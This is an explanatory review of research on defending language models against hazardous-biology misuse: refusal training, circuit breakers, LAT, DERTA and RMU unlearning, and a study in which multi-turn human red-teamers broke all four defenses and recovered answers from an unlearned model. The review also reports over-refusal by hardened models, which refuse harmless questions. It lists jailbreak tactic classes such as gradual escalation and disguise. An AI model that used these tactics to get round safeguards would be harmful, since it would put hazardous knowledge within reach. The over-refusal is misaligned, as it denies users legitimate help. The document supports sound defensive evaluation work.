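# Multi-turn human red-teaming of AI refusals and unlearning for hazardous biology

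## How models are kept from giving out hazardous biology, and how attacks on them are scored

Large language models learn from text that includes much of the published literature on microbiology and virology, and some of that knowledge could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers have three main safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Input and output classifiers are separate models that read a conversation or an answer and block it if it looks hazardous.

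A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes a model give content its safeguards are meant to withhold. Red-teaming means looking for jailbreaks to find weaknesses, and people or programs can do it. In 2024, developers of new defenses tested them mainly against programs that attack with a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same defenses hold against people who attack over several messages.

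### Refusal training

To train refusals, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a safe answer (usually an apology and a refusal), and adjusts the model until it gives the safe answer a high probability. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, write the standard objective as follows, averaged over all training pairs:

loss = −log P(r | q) = −Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

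Here q is the harmful request, r is the safe answer (a refusal), and rᵢ is the i-th token of r (a word or piece of a word). A language model writes one token at a time, and each term in the sum is large when the model gives a low probability to the refusal's next token, given the request and the refusal's earlier tokens.

Refusals in the training data nearly always open with "Sorry" or "I cannot", so the model gets a lot of practice at refusing in the first few words and almost no practice at refusing later. Yuan and colleagues put 800 attack queries to two versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and counted where the refusals fell. The version with 8 billion parameters refused 478 times within the first five tokens and twice after them. The version with 70 billion parameters refused 441 times within the first five tokens and twice after them. The model therefore has to decide whether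 to refuse from the request alone, which may not contain enough information, and its training does little to make it stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Li, Han and colleagues point out that the training conversations are also frequently short, often a single exchange.

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue from a range of earlier work that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. If they are right, a refusal-trained model can still write the harmful answer, and an attacker only has to find an input the training did not cover.

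### Circuit breakers, LAT and DERTA

Circuit breakers work on a model's internal states. As a model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, and later layers use these numbers to choose the next token. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. On the harmful set they minimize a rerouting loss:

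rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

In this formula, h is the frozen model's internal state on a harmful passage and h′ is the new model's state on the same passage. Their cosine similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A similarity of 0.8 therefore adds 0.8 to the loss, while similarities of 0 and −0.3 add nothing, so training stops separating the two states once they are at right angles. The later layers no longer receive the pattern they relied on to produce the harmful text, and the output breaks off or becomes incoherent. On the ordinary set, a retain loss penalizes the distance between the old and new states, which keeps the model's other behavior roughly as it was. Over the course of training, the weight on rerouting falls by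 half and the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to the same value.

Zou and colleagues often left the harmful requests out of the training set and kept only the harmful answers, because a model that refuses well would otherwise not enter the states they wanted to change. They also argue that the internal state behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack used, so a defense aimed at that state should stop attacks it was not trained on. Their own tests supported this. Across ten conditions, the basic version of the method, Representation Rerouting (RR), cut the average rate of harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8%. CYGNET, a version that adds further controls on internal states, cut it to 0.8%. One condition used prompts that people had written in advance, and the rate there was zero with both versions. However, none of the conditions involved a person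 adapting to the model's replies, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the defense generalizes poorly to multi-turn conversations.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works inside the network, but it keeps refusal as the goal and makes the practice harder. Ordinary adversarial training shows a model hostile inputs and trains it to refuse them anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues disturb the internal states directly. They treat the model as two functions: f turns a prompt x into internal states, and g turns those states into an answer. Training then alternates between two steps:

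adversary: choose δ to minimize loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

model: choose weights to minimize loss(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

The disturbance δ has a fixed maximum size, since an unlimited one could force any output. Within that limit, the adversary searches for the internal disturbance that best produces the harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse despite it. The jailbreak experiments applied disturbances at four layers spread through the network.

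Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with plain refusal training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against attacks that write the opening words of the model's answer for it, the original model complied 48.8% of the time, the version with extra refusal training 13.5%, and the version with LAT (combined with a related form of adversarial training) 6.8%. Against PAIR, a program in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts, extra refusal training raised the rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while LAT lowered it to 3.3%. The LAT version scored slightly lower than the original on a test of general knowledge, 61.3% compared with 63.8%. The researchers found the LAT model relatively difficult to break by hand, but they did succeed.

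DERTA, short for Decoupled Refusal Training, goes after the position problem that Yuan and colleagues had measured. Each training example contains a harmful request q, a safe answer r and a harmful answer b, and the loss has two parts:

loss = −log P(r | q, b₁ … bₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, b₁ … bₜ₋₁)

The left-hand part gives the model the request and the beginning of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and trains it to continue with the safe answer. The sum on the right trains the model to produce "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. The harmful tokens are never targets, so the model does not learn to write them. DERTA reduced the average success rate of six attacks on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 34.9% to 2.2%. Training at every position seems to matter. When the untuned 70-billion-parameter model was trained with a rival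 method that teaches one switch from harm to refusal per example, one of the six attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 4.0% for DERTA.

DERTA thus lets a model refuse at any point in a single answer, but that does not mean it also helps across a whole conversation. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that the developers of existing defenses may not have considered multi-turn attackers at all.

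### What unlearning promises

All of these methods may leave the knowledge in the model, where someone could still reach it. Unlearning is meant to remove it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reason that a jailbreak is of little use against a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, because an attacker who gets past the refusal has nothing to extract. Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Claiming that a model lacks the knowledge is stronger than claiming that it will refuse, and easier to refute, since a single conversation that brings back the knowledge shows that some of it survived. Unlearning can also hinder legitimate users, because much of the science is dual-use. Li, Pan and colleagues propose that developers serve the unlearned model to the public and give approved researchers,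 such as virologists, access to the original.

### HarmBench and WMDP-Bio

Refusal and unlearning need different tests. In 2024, researchers usually tested refusal with *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 510 harmful requests assembled from the usage policies of four AI companies. The requests fall into seven subject categories, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons together with drugs. Most of them have nothing to do with biology, so a high score against HarmBench is evidence about refusals in general. Li, Han and colleagues used 240 of the requests, leaving out those about copyright. Some come with a passage of background text, which makes them more specific and harder to answer with a search engine. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes searching for answers to each of 20 such requests and found none, but did find answers to half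 of a sample from an older test set.

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful task, even when the content it produces is wrong. For example, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to write a malicious program, whether or not the program would run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. The distinction matters a lot in biology, because a confident answer full of errors counts as a jailbreak even though it may not help anyone.

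WMDP-Bio instead tests knowledge, using the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The full benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *RippleBench* (2025) counts 1,273 biology questions. The benchmark is still in use, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare a new unlearning method with RMU.

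The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public list of questions about the most dangerous steps in making a weapon would itself help someone make one. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and had experts remove anything sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set, and found that models scored about the same on it as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge. They warn, though, that a model with a high score may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

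Models can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without any knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) identified 405 questions, nearly a third of WMDP-Bio, that three models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. For their unlearning experiment, Li, Han and colleagues converted 43 questions into open-ended ones. This removes the shortcut, but with so few questions, each one is worth 2.3 percentage points.

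### Attack success rate

Researchers report the outcome of such tests as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack obtained a response graded as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a given attack and model, as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(answerᵢ)

where N is the number of attempts and the grader c gives 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to any other. The number depends a good deal on how the grading works. They found that letting a model write longer or shorter answers could shift the ASR by up to 30% under older grading rules, and so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Automated graders also make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues checked theirs by hand and estimated that for some attacks most of the supposed successes might be false. Li, Han and colleagues used both a language model and human reviewers to grade the HarmBench results.

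When several attacks run against the same model, an ensemble ASR pools them. It counts a request as broken if any one of the attacks breaks it. Suppose that three attacks each try the same five requests:

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | held | held | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | held | broken |
| 3 | held | broken | held | broken |
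| 4 | held | held | held | held |
| 5 | held | held | broken | broken |
| **ASR** | **40%** | **40%** | **20%** | **80%** |

In this invented case, each attack breaks at most two requests, but together the three attacks break all but one. The ensemble's score can never be lower than the best single attack's, and it is much higher when the attacks succeed on different requests. Li, Han and colleagues treat the ensemble score as an upper bound on what automated attacks achieve, but it bounds only the six attacks they ran, with the default settings.

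### Programs and people as attackers

Those six are all single-turn attacks, meaning each attempt fits in one message. Four of them (AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot) need only the model's outputs. AutoPrompt and GCG also need the weights, because they use the model's gradients, the signals that guide training, to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. Outsiders cannot run these two directly on a model whose weights are private. Both are also slow; Mazeika and colleagues put GCG at 20 minutes per test case on a model with 7 billion parameters.

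A person at a chat window has much less access. The red-teamers whom Li, Han and colleagues employed could not see the weights or output probabilities, edit the model's earlier answers, or write the start of its next one. They could choose among three settings for output randomness and continue the conversation. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several messages, so the attacker can respond to the model's answers along the way. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves in small steps towards a harmful one, so each message may look innocent when read alone.

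Automated and human attackers also work under different limits. A program typically stops after a set number of steps or amount of computing, while the human red-teamers on HarmBench stopped when their time ran out, and they cost far more per request. Equal success rates would therefore not mean that a program and a person had spent equal effort.

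## The controlled comparison of human and automated attacks on four hardened models

In August 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, and UC Berkeley published an experiment comparing human and automated attacks on the same defended models, using the same requests. On the three defenses tested against both, human red-teamers succeeded on 20 to 65 percentage points more of the requests than six automated attacks combined.

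### Requests, models and red-teamers

The 240 requests came from HarmBench's test set. Of these, 54 were about misinformation, 53 about illegal activities, 52 about cybercrime, 42 about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, 21 about harassment and 18 about general harm.

All four defended models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so differences between them do not come from different starting models. RR, LAT and DERTA have public weights, but CYGNET does not, so Li and colleagues accessed it through the API of its maker, Gray Swan AI, between July 27 and August 7, 2024. They left out defenses trained against one particular attack, which might look strong only because the test resembled their training. They also added no input or output classifiers, so the results reflect the models' own behavior.

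The vast majority of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release, along with two multimodal models. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six red-teamers worked on each defense.

### How an attempt became a counted jailbreak

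Each request went through up to five stages:

1. A first red-teamer had at most 30 minutes and rated the result as failed, partially successful (the model answered some parts of the request) or fully successful.
2. After a partial success, a second red-teamer started from scratch, knowing nothing about the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked any full success against HarmBench's grading rules.
4. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer started from scratch, and a second reviewer checked any full success that came of this.
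5. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, graded every conversation that a reviewer had approved. The request counted as broken only if GPT-4o also found a harmful answer somewhere in the conversation.

An outright failure at the first stage was final. Some requests therefore got only one attempt, and none got more than three.

Counting successful attacks on CYGNET required an extra rule. Gray Swan AI's chat page ends a conversation as soon as the circuit breaker detects harmful content, but API users can continue. The red-teamers first ignored this cutoff, then went back to identify the requests on which they could succeed only after the circuit breaker had fired. The main result excludes those 17 requests, giving a success rate of 70.4% (169 of 240). Including them would raise the rate to 77.5%.

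### Results

| Defense | Human red-teamers | Six automated attacks together | Best single automated attack | Human lead over the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) | 19.6 points |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (quoted) | 0% (quoted) | 70.4 points, from unlike tests |

Of the 240 requests, human attackers succeeded on 124 against RR, while the automated attacks together succeeded on 20. The counts were 181 and 24 against LAT, and 211 and 164 against DERTA. Chance could plausibly move a human success rate by about six percentage points in either direction, which is much less than any of the gaps.

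Li and colleagues did not run automated attacks on CYGNET. The zeros they report come from its makers, Zou and colleagues, who used the same set of requests. The two teams may have given the model different system prompts, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two teams' figures directly. Zou and colleagues' only result above zero was 7.9%, for an attack that alters the numerical representation of the input inside the model. Li and colleagues excluded this result because someone typing into a chat window cannot carry out such an attack.

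The two teams got similar results when they ran the same attacks on RR. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 0.0% for AutoDAN, 2.5% for GCG and 7.5% for PAIR, while Li and colleagues measured 0.4%, 2.9% and 5.4%. RR's low success rates under automated attack therefore do not seem to depend on who ran the test.

The human lead was smallest on DERTA, mainly because automated attacks had already succeeded on most of the requests. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, the DERTA paper, had reported very low attack success on a much larger Llama 3 model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that individual automated attacks succeeded on 16.2% to 35.0% of requests. Because different attacks tended to succeed on different requests, at least one worked on 68.3% of them.

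According to the paper's summary, human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses with reported single-digit success rates under automated attack. That description fits LAT and CYGNET best. The human success rate on RR was well below 70%, and the team's own automated tests had already shown DERTA to be weak. The LAT result is the strongest evidence in the study because the same team ran both kinds of attack on it, and no single automated attack succeeded on more than 5.8% of requests, while human attackers succeeded on three in four.

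Successful attacks were quick, averaging 12.6 minutes on DERTA, 13.9 on RR, 16.5 on CYGNET and 17.3 on LAT. Li and colleagues note that these times do not follow the success rates: people broke RR least often, but their successful attacks on it were fairly quick. The averages cover only successful attempts, and the 30-minute limit removed the slow cases, so they are a poor measure of total effort. If every unbroken request took one full half hour and every broken one took the average time, the labor per success would be roughly 17 minutes on DERTA, 27 on LAT, 29 on CYGNET and 42 on RR, rising as the success rate falls. The true figures depend on how often a second or third person had to try, but even 42 minutes is little for a determined attacker.

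The red-teamers could use as many messages as they liked, and 91.62% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn. This percentage reflects how the red-teamers chose to work. Li and colleagues suggest limiting red-teamers to a single message as a future experiment.

### Why CYGNET and RR changed places

A developer who looked only at automated tests would have chosen CYGNET over RR. Zou and colleagues had tested both under ten conditions, and CYGNET did better in eight and tied at zero in the other two. Human red-teamers then succeeded on 45 more requests against CYGNET than against RR. This difference of 18.7 points is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that automated success rates are not necessarily a good guide to how well a model will resist human attackers.

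Part of the reason is probably that once a model scores zero on nearly every automated attack, the score can't show whether its defense is secure or fails just outside the tested cases. Zou and colleagues had also chosen RR's settings using prewritten attacks from HarmBench's validation set, a separate group of requests for tuning. When they trained versions of RR on single categories of harm, each version protected best against the kind of request it had trained on. A person can move away from those cases in many ways, such as rephrasing a request or changing the subject and returning to it later.

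RR and CYGNET also behaved differently after a failed attempt. In an optional survey published with the results of Li and colleagues, red-teamers reported that one gibberish reply from RR spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to return to an earlier point or start again. CYGNET stayed coherent after its circuit breaker fired, and one red-teamer found that a conversation could continue even after a refusal. A single-turn test cannot detect this difference because it ends at the first reply. The difference cannot explain the whole reversal, though, because CYGNET's 70.4% excludes everything that the red-teamers obtained only after a circuit break.

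Differences in the red-teamers' practice and skill may also have affected the scores. In the survey, red-teamers compare DERTA with RR, CYGNET with DERTA, and LAT with CYGNET, which suggests that they worked on RR first, when the 240 requests were new to them. Practice could have raised their scores on the later models. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the group of red-teamers changed during the project and that their skill varied, although everyone received the same training.

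The comparison between RR and LAT does not rely on borrowed scores. The two looked almost equally strong under the six automated attacks, which broke 20 requests on RR and 24 on LAT, but people broke 124 and 181. Automated and human testing both ranked DERTA as the weakest of the four defenses, and the two rankings differed only in the order of CYGNET and RR. However, the automated results gave almost no indication of how far apart the stronger defenses were, or that people could break each of them on more than half of the requests.

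A defense can refuse too many ordinary requests and still give way to a patient attacker. RR's resistance came with more refusals. When Zou and colleagues added RR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of requests from real conversations that the model refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The DERTA paper reports a larger problem on a set of questions that only sound harmful. Its 70-billion-parameter model was oversensitive on 64.0% of them, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training, though adding 200 such questions to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0%. The red-teamers noticed this too, and one of them, comparing the defenses, wrote that "as a user, I wouldn't want to use any of them".

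### The chemical and biological requests

The 42 chemical and biological requests are the part of the experiment closest to hazardous biology, but they provide only limited evidence about it. Mazeika and colleagues grouped weapons with drugs, so a successful attack may have nothing to do with a pathogen. Each request changes the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and chance alone could move a rate near 50% by about 15 points either way. The sample is large enough to reveal a collapse but too small to rank four defenses reliably.

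People failed to break DERTA on only 29 of the 240 requests, so even if all 29 were in this category, they still succeeded on at least 13 of its 42 requests. The overall results give no such minimum for the other three defenses, because people failed on more than 42 requests with each of them.

A success here is also weak evidence of danger, because HarmBench counts wrong answers as successes and most of the red-teamers had no scientific training to help them spot errors. The category measures refusal, meaning whether a model can be led to cooperate on a forbidden topic. Measuring whether the model reveals real biological knowledge requires a separate test, which Li and colleagues ran on an unlearned model.

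### Objections and replies

Li and colleagues caution against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison of human and automated attacks, because the two kinds of attacker differed in their access to the model and in the number of messages they could send. They defend this design by arguing that people who misuse a chatbot normally converse with it and have no access to its weights. They considered adding Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, but no code for it was available at the time. Because the experiment changed both the kind of attacker and the number of turns, its results do not show how much each contributed.

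Li and colleagues accept that a comparison at equal cost might come out differently, because human red-teaming costs so much more than automated attacks. But a real attacker usually wants a few answers, not 240, and can spend more than half an hour on each or bring in more people. This reply seems strong for biological weapons, where one useful answer might be worth days of work. It is weaker for spam or harassment, where an attacker needs volume and the cost of each success matters a lot.

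Up to three people could try each request, which raised the human rate above what one person would have achieved alone. Li and colleagues made a similar allowance for the automated attacks by pooling the results of all six. However, the human red-teamers made no second attempt after an outright failure, which probably lowered their rate. The published rates combine first and later attempts, so they don't measure the chance that a single red-teamer succeeds.

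The grading also differed. People judged human attacks before GPT-4o did, whereas GPT-4o judged automated attacks first and a person then reviewed only the answers it had marked as harmful. An attack of either kind counted as a success only if GPT-4o and at least one person agreed, but the grading of human attacks was stricter because both the red-teamer and a reviewer had to approve each success. Of the human attacks that people had approved, GPT-4o rejected 11.6% on RR, 11.3% on LAT, 8.7% on CYGNET and 5.7% on DERTA. Without this last filter, the human success rates on RR and LAT would have been about 58% and 85%.

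GPT-4o could have missed successful automated attacks by classing harmful answers as harmless. To check this, Li and colleagues had people read 100 randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o had classed as harmless, and the readers found no harmful ones. A sample of 100 with no errors still allows a true error rate of up to about 3%. If GPT-4o had missed successes on a further 3% of the 240 requests for each of the six attacks, with no overlap between them, the pooled rate on RR would rise from 8.3% to about 26%. Even under this extreme assumption, the automated attacks would succeed at half the human rate. GPT-4o more often made the opposite mistake, counting answers as successes when they were incomplete, had nothing to do with the request, or simply repeated text from the prompt. The human reviewers removed these.

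The choice of models limits the findings more seriously. Li and colleagues applied every defense to one model with 8 billion parameters, which makes the defenses comparable but does not show how larger models would behave. The DERTA paper found that its method helped models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although only against automated attacks. Li and colleagues also did not compare the defenses with an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the study does not show how much harder the defenses made the red-teamers' work. Several red-teamers called LAT stronger than most models they had worked on, while one found it only marginally harder to break than the ordinary Llama 3.

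Li and colleagues deliberately left out the other protections that many commercial systems add around the model. A classifier that reads the whole conversation, for example, might catch an attack that the model misses. They also did not penalize red-teamers for sending many messages, and suggest that future defenses could limit the rate of requests. Their results therefore describe models without added filters and do not give the success rate of attacks on a complete product.

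The developers of three of the four defenses had not claimed that their methods would withstand long conversations. Zou and colleagues, who made both RR and CYGNET, limited their conclusion to single-turn conversations. The DERTA paper lists its single-turn training data as a limitation and says that its developers expected the method to extend to several turns but had not verified this. Li and colleagues' results do not contradict those claims, but they show that a developer who took a near-zero score on single-message attacks as a sign of safety in ordinary use would have been badly mistaken.

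### The released conversations

Li and colleagues collected the successful attacks in a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 2,912 prompts across 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 per conversation. Each entry records the main tactic, the time taken, the randomness setting and the red-teamer's comments. The researchers intend the dataset for testing defenses, training automated attackers that work over several turns, and finding ideas for new automated attacks.

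Red-teamers assigned each conversation to one of seven broad classes, which Scale AI had developed over dozens of commercial projects:

- direct requests
- getting the model to repeat or expand on harmful statements
- gradual escalation
- supplying material that steers the answer
- disguising the harmful content
- prescribing a format for the answer
- placing the request in a different context

Many attacks combined several of these tactics, but each conversation is labeled only with its main one. Disguise, gradual escalation and direct requests all worked against all four defenses. The success of direct requests is surprising because the models had been hardened against much more elaborate attacks.

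Before releasing the dataset, the researchers removed all the models' answers and many of the conversations on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Lawyers checked the rest against US export controls, and the developers of the defenses saw the findings in advance. According to its page about the study, Scale AI shares the prompts with people who apply for access, for research only and under a non-commercial license. Scale AI's *MHJ* (2024), the collection that holds the dataset, also contains the weights of the unlearned model from the biology test.

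The published rates imply 685 successful HarmBench conversations across the four defenses, so the public set is missing at least 148, not counting any from the biology test. Withholding them was sensible, but it leaves outside researchers with much less data on biology than on how people get past refusals in general.

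## Conversations that recover biology knowledge from an unlearned model

To test for knowledge rather than refusal, Li, Han and colleagues applied RMU, an unlearning method, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Human red-teamers then got the model to answer 22 of 43 biology questions correctly, twice as many as six automated attacks combined. Whether this shows that the knowledge survived unlearning depends on what RMU does to a model and what counted as a recovered answer.

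### How RMU works

RMU uses a forget set of text representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues built the forget set from research papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions and used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also prepared a retain set of harmless biology, but unlearning worked better when the two sets were very different, because similar text helped the model relearn what it had lost.

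Before training, the program draws a random direction u in the space of the model's internal states and keeps it fixed. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The model reads a hazardous passage, and the program records its internal state at one early layer.
2. The forget loss measures how far this state is from a target point along u.
3. The model and a frozen copy of the original both read an ordinary passage, and the retain loss measures how far apart their states are.
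4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

With h for the frozen copy's state and h′ for the state of the model in training, the losses are:

forget loss = ‖h′(hazardous text) − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖h′(ordinary text) − h(ordinary text)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars with the exponent stand for the squared distance between two states. The number c sets how far out the target lies, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary text. Li, Han and colleagues searched over settings and chose c = 50 and α = 5,000. A given squared distance on ordinary text therefore adds 5,000 times as much to the training loss as the same distance on hazardous text.

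The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for any hazardous passage, so the model answers wrongly or writes gibberish. Circuit breakers also change the model's internal state, but they only turn it away from its original direction, while RMU pulls it towards one fixed point. The first version of RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues called CUT, pushed the state in a more meaningful direction, along the difference between the model's representations of a novice and an expert in the subject.

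RMU changes weights in only a few neighboring layers. In the model that Li, Han and colleagues built, these were three early layers out of 32. Any biology knowledge in the other 29 layers remains, which is a reason to suspect that RMU blocks access to the knowledge without erasing it.

The first tests gave little sign of this. CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li, Pan and colleagues also tried the automated attack GCG on a larger model, Yi-34B, using only two questions, one of them on biology. GCG got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

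### The red-teaming test

The 43 questions were open-ended, so the model had to produce each answer itself. Li, Han and colleagues first planned to allow 30 minutes per attempt, as on HarmBench, but the red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found that too short. The researchers then dropped the limit, let the red-teamers choose their questions, made sure no two people worked on the same one, and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. People graded every submission because the HarmBench grader could not judge technical biology.

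| Attack | Questions recovered (of 43) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 22 | 51.2% |
| Six automated attacks together | 11 | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 5 | 11.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5 | 11.6% |
| GCG | 4 | 9.3% |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 4.7% |
| PAIR | 1 | 2.3% |
| Zero-Shot | 1 | 2.3% |

People beat the best single automated attack by 39.6 percentage points, or 17 questions, and all six combined by 25.6 points, or 11 questions. PAIR, the best automated attack on two of the HarmBench defenses, tied for last on the unlearned model. Most successful conversations (85.7%) took more than one turn.

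The human success rate was lower than for any of the four HarmBench defenses, although only half a point below the rate for RR. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the rates, since the questions, time limits and grading all differed. A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average, so the 22 successes would account for about seven and a half hours. The other 232 hours or so must have gone into failed attempts and learning how the model behaved. In total, that is nearly 11 hours of work per recovered answer, compared with well under an hour per success on HarmBench by the rough estimate in the previous section. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge, but they left testing this to future work.

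### What 43 questions can establish

With a sample of 43, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, and the pooled automated rate from about 14% to 41%. These ranges overlap, but the two rates may still differ. People and programs faced the same questions, so the strength of the comparison depends on how many questions only one side recovered, which Li, Han and colleagues do not report.

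People recovered 22 questions and the programs recovered 11, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many of the questions were the same. If people recovered all 11 of the programs' questions, two equally good methods would produce a gap this lopsided by chance about once in 1,000 experiments. If people recovered none of those 11, chance would produce the gap about once in 12 experiments, which is much weaker evidence. People's lead over the best single attack is more secure, since chance would produce it less than once in 500 experiments even in the worst case.

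So people very probably did better than any one program and probably better than all six, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The total of 22 may also understate what people could do, because the red-teamers chose their own questions and may have spent little or no effort on some questions.

### What a recovered answer proves

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) argue that if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should be able to recover it, so any recovery shows that unlearning suppressed the knowledge without removing it. RMU failed this standard 22 times. The standard seems right as a definition, but a recovered answer counts as a failure only if it came from the model and not from the conversation.

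An attacker can easily supply part of the answer without meaning to. Diamant and colleagues gave up on including PAIR in their tests because the language model that wrote the attacks kept putting clues into the prompts. They could catch prompts that stated the answer outright, but not those that hinted at it. A person could also give away clues over many messages. This is less of a concern here because the red-teamers were untrained and had little expert knowledge to pass on, but Li, Han and colleagues do not report whether the red-teamers had seen the correct answers.

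*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a 2025 study of unlearned and refusal-trained models, avoids the problem by using only attacks that have to work for any question, so an attack cannot contain the answer to a particular one. In a human conversation, the red-teamer's messages could contain the answer.

Luck and lenient grading could also have raised the total. A person can ask repeatedly and submit only the best reply. But WMDP-Bio questions have known correct answers, which makes them easier to grade than most HarmBench requests, and a success had to contain the right fact. Each success is therefore better evidence of knowledge than any HarmBench result, though it is still one isolated fact from a set that experts had screened for danger.

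Running the same test on the untouched Llama-3-8B-Instruct would help to settle how much knowledge survived. Li, Han and colleagues compared the model's multiple-choice scores before and after RMU, but not its open-ended answers. Without that baseline, 22 out of 43 could mean that people recovered half of the model's original knowledge or nearly all of it. Diamant and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. Allowing for lucky guesses among four options, this suggests the model could answer about 59% of the questions without guessing, or 25 out of 43. If the 43 questions were typical, the red-teamers may have recovered most of the original knowledge. This estimate is rough, because the untouched model might do better with someone questioning it for hours, or worse without options to choose from.

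The other comparison is with a model that never learned the biology. If red-teamers also got "correct" answers from that model, those answers must have come from hints, luck or lenient grading, and the researchers could subtract them from the unlearned model's score.

Even so, RMU most likely left much of the knowledge in place and made it hard to reach. The 11 hours per answer support this, as do the red-teamers' comments. One called the model "definitely the most challenging I've seen so far". They also noticed that the model would be less useful to ordinary users, because it often refused harmless questions. One red-teamer could hardly discuss any topic near the target.

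### Rephrased questions and internal probes

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) viewed RMU more favorably in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested eight unlearning methods by rewording WMDP-Bio questions in several fixed ways, with no conversation. RMU's score stayed at about 30%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. ELM, which trains a model to avoid the words an expert would use, did as well as RMU on the original questions, but one simple change to the prompt raised its score to 57.3%.

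Jang and colleagues also used linear probes, which are small classifiers meant to read the correct answer from a model's internal states, whatever the model writes. The probes found nothing meaningful after RMU. Li, Pan and colleagues had reported much the same for CUT, which they took as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge.

A failed probe shows only that the model isn't using the knowledge on that prompt. RMU overwrites internal states on hazardous text, so a probe that reads those states will find them scrambled even if the later layers still hold the knowledge. With ELM, the change to the prompt that restored the model's answers also let the probes detect them, although the weights were the same. None of the rewordings made a difference for RMU, but fixed rewordings test far less than a person who can adapt to each reply.

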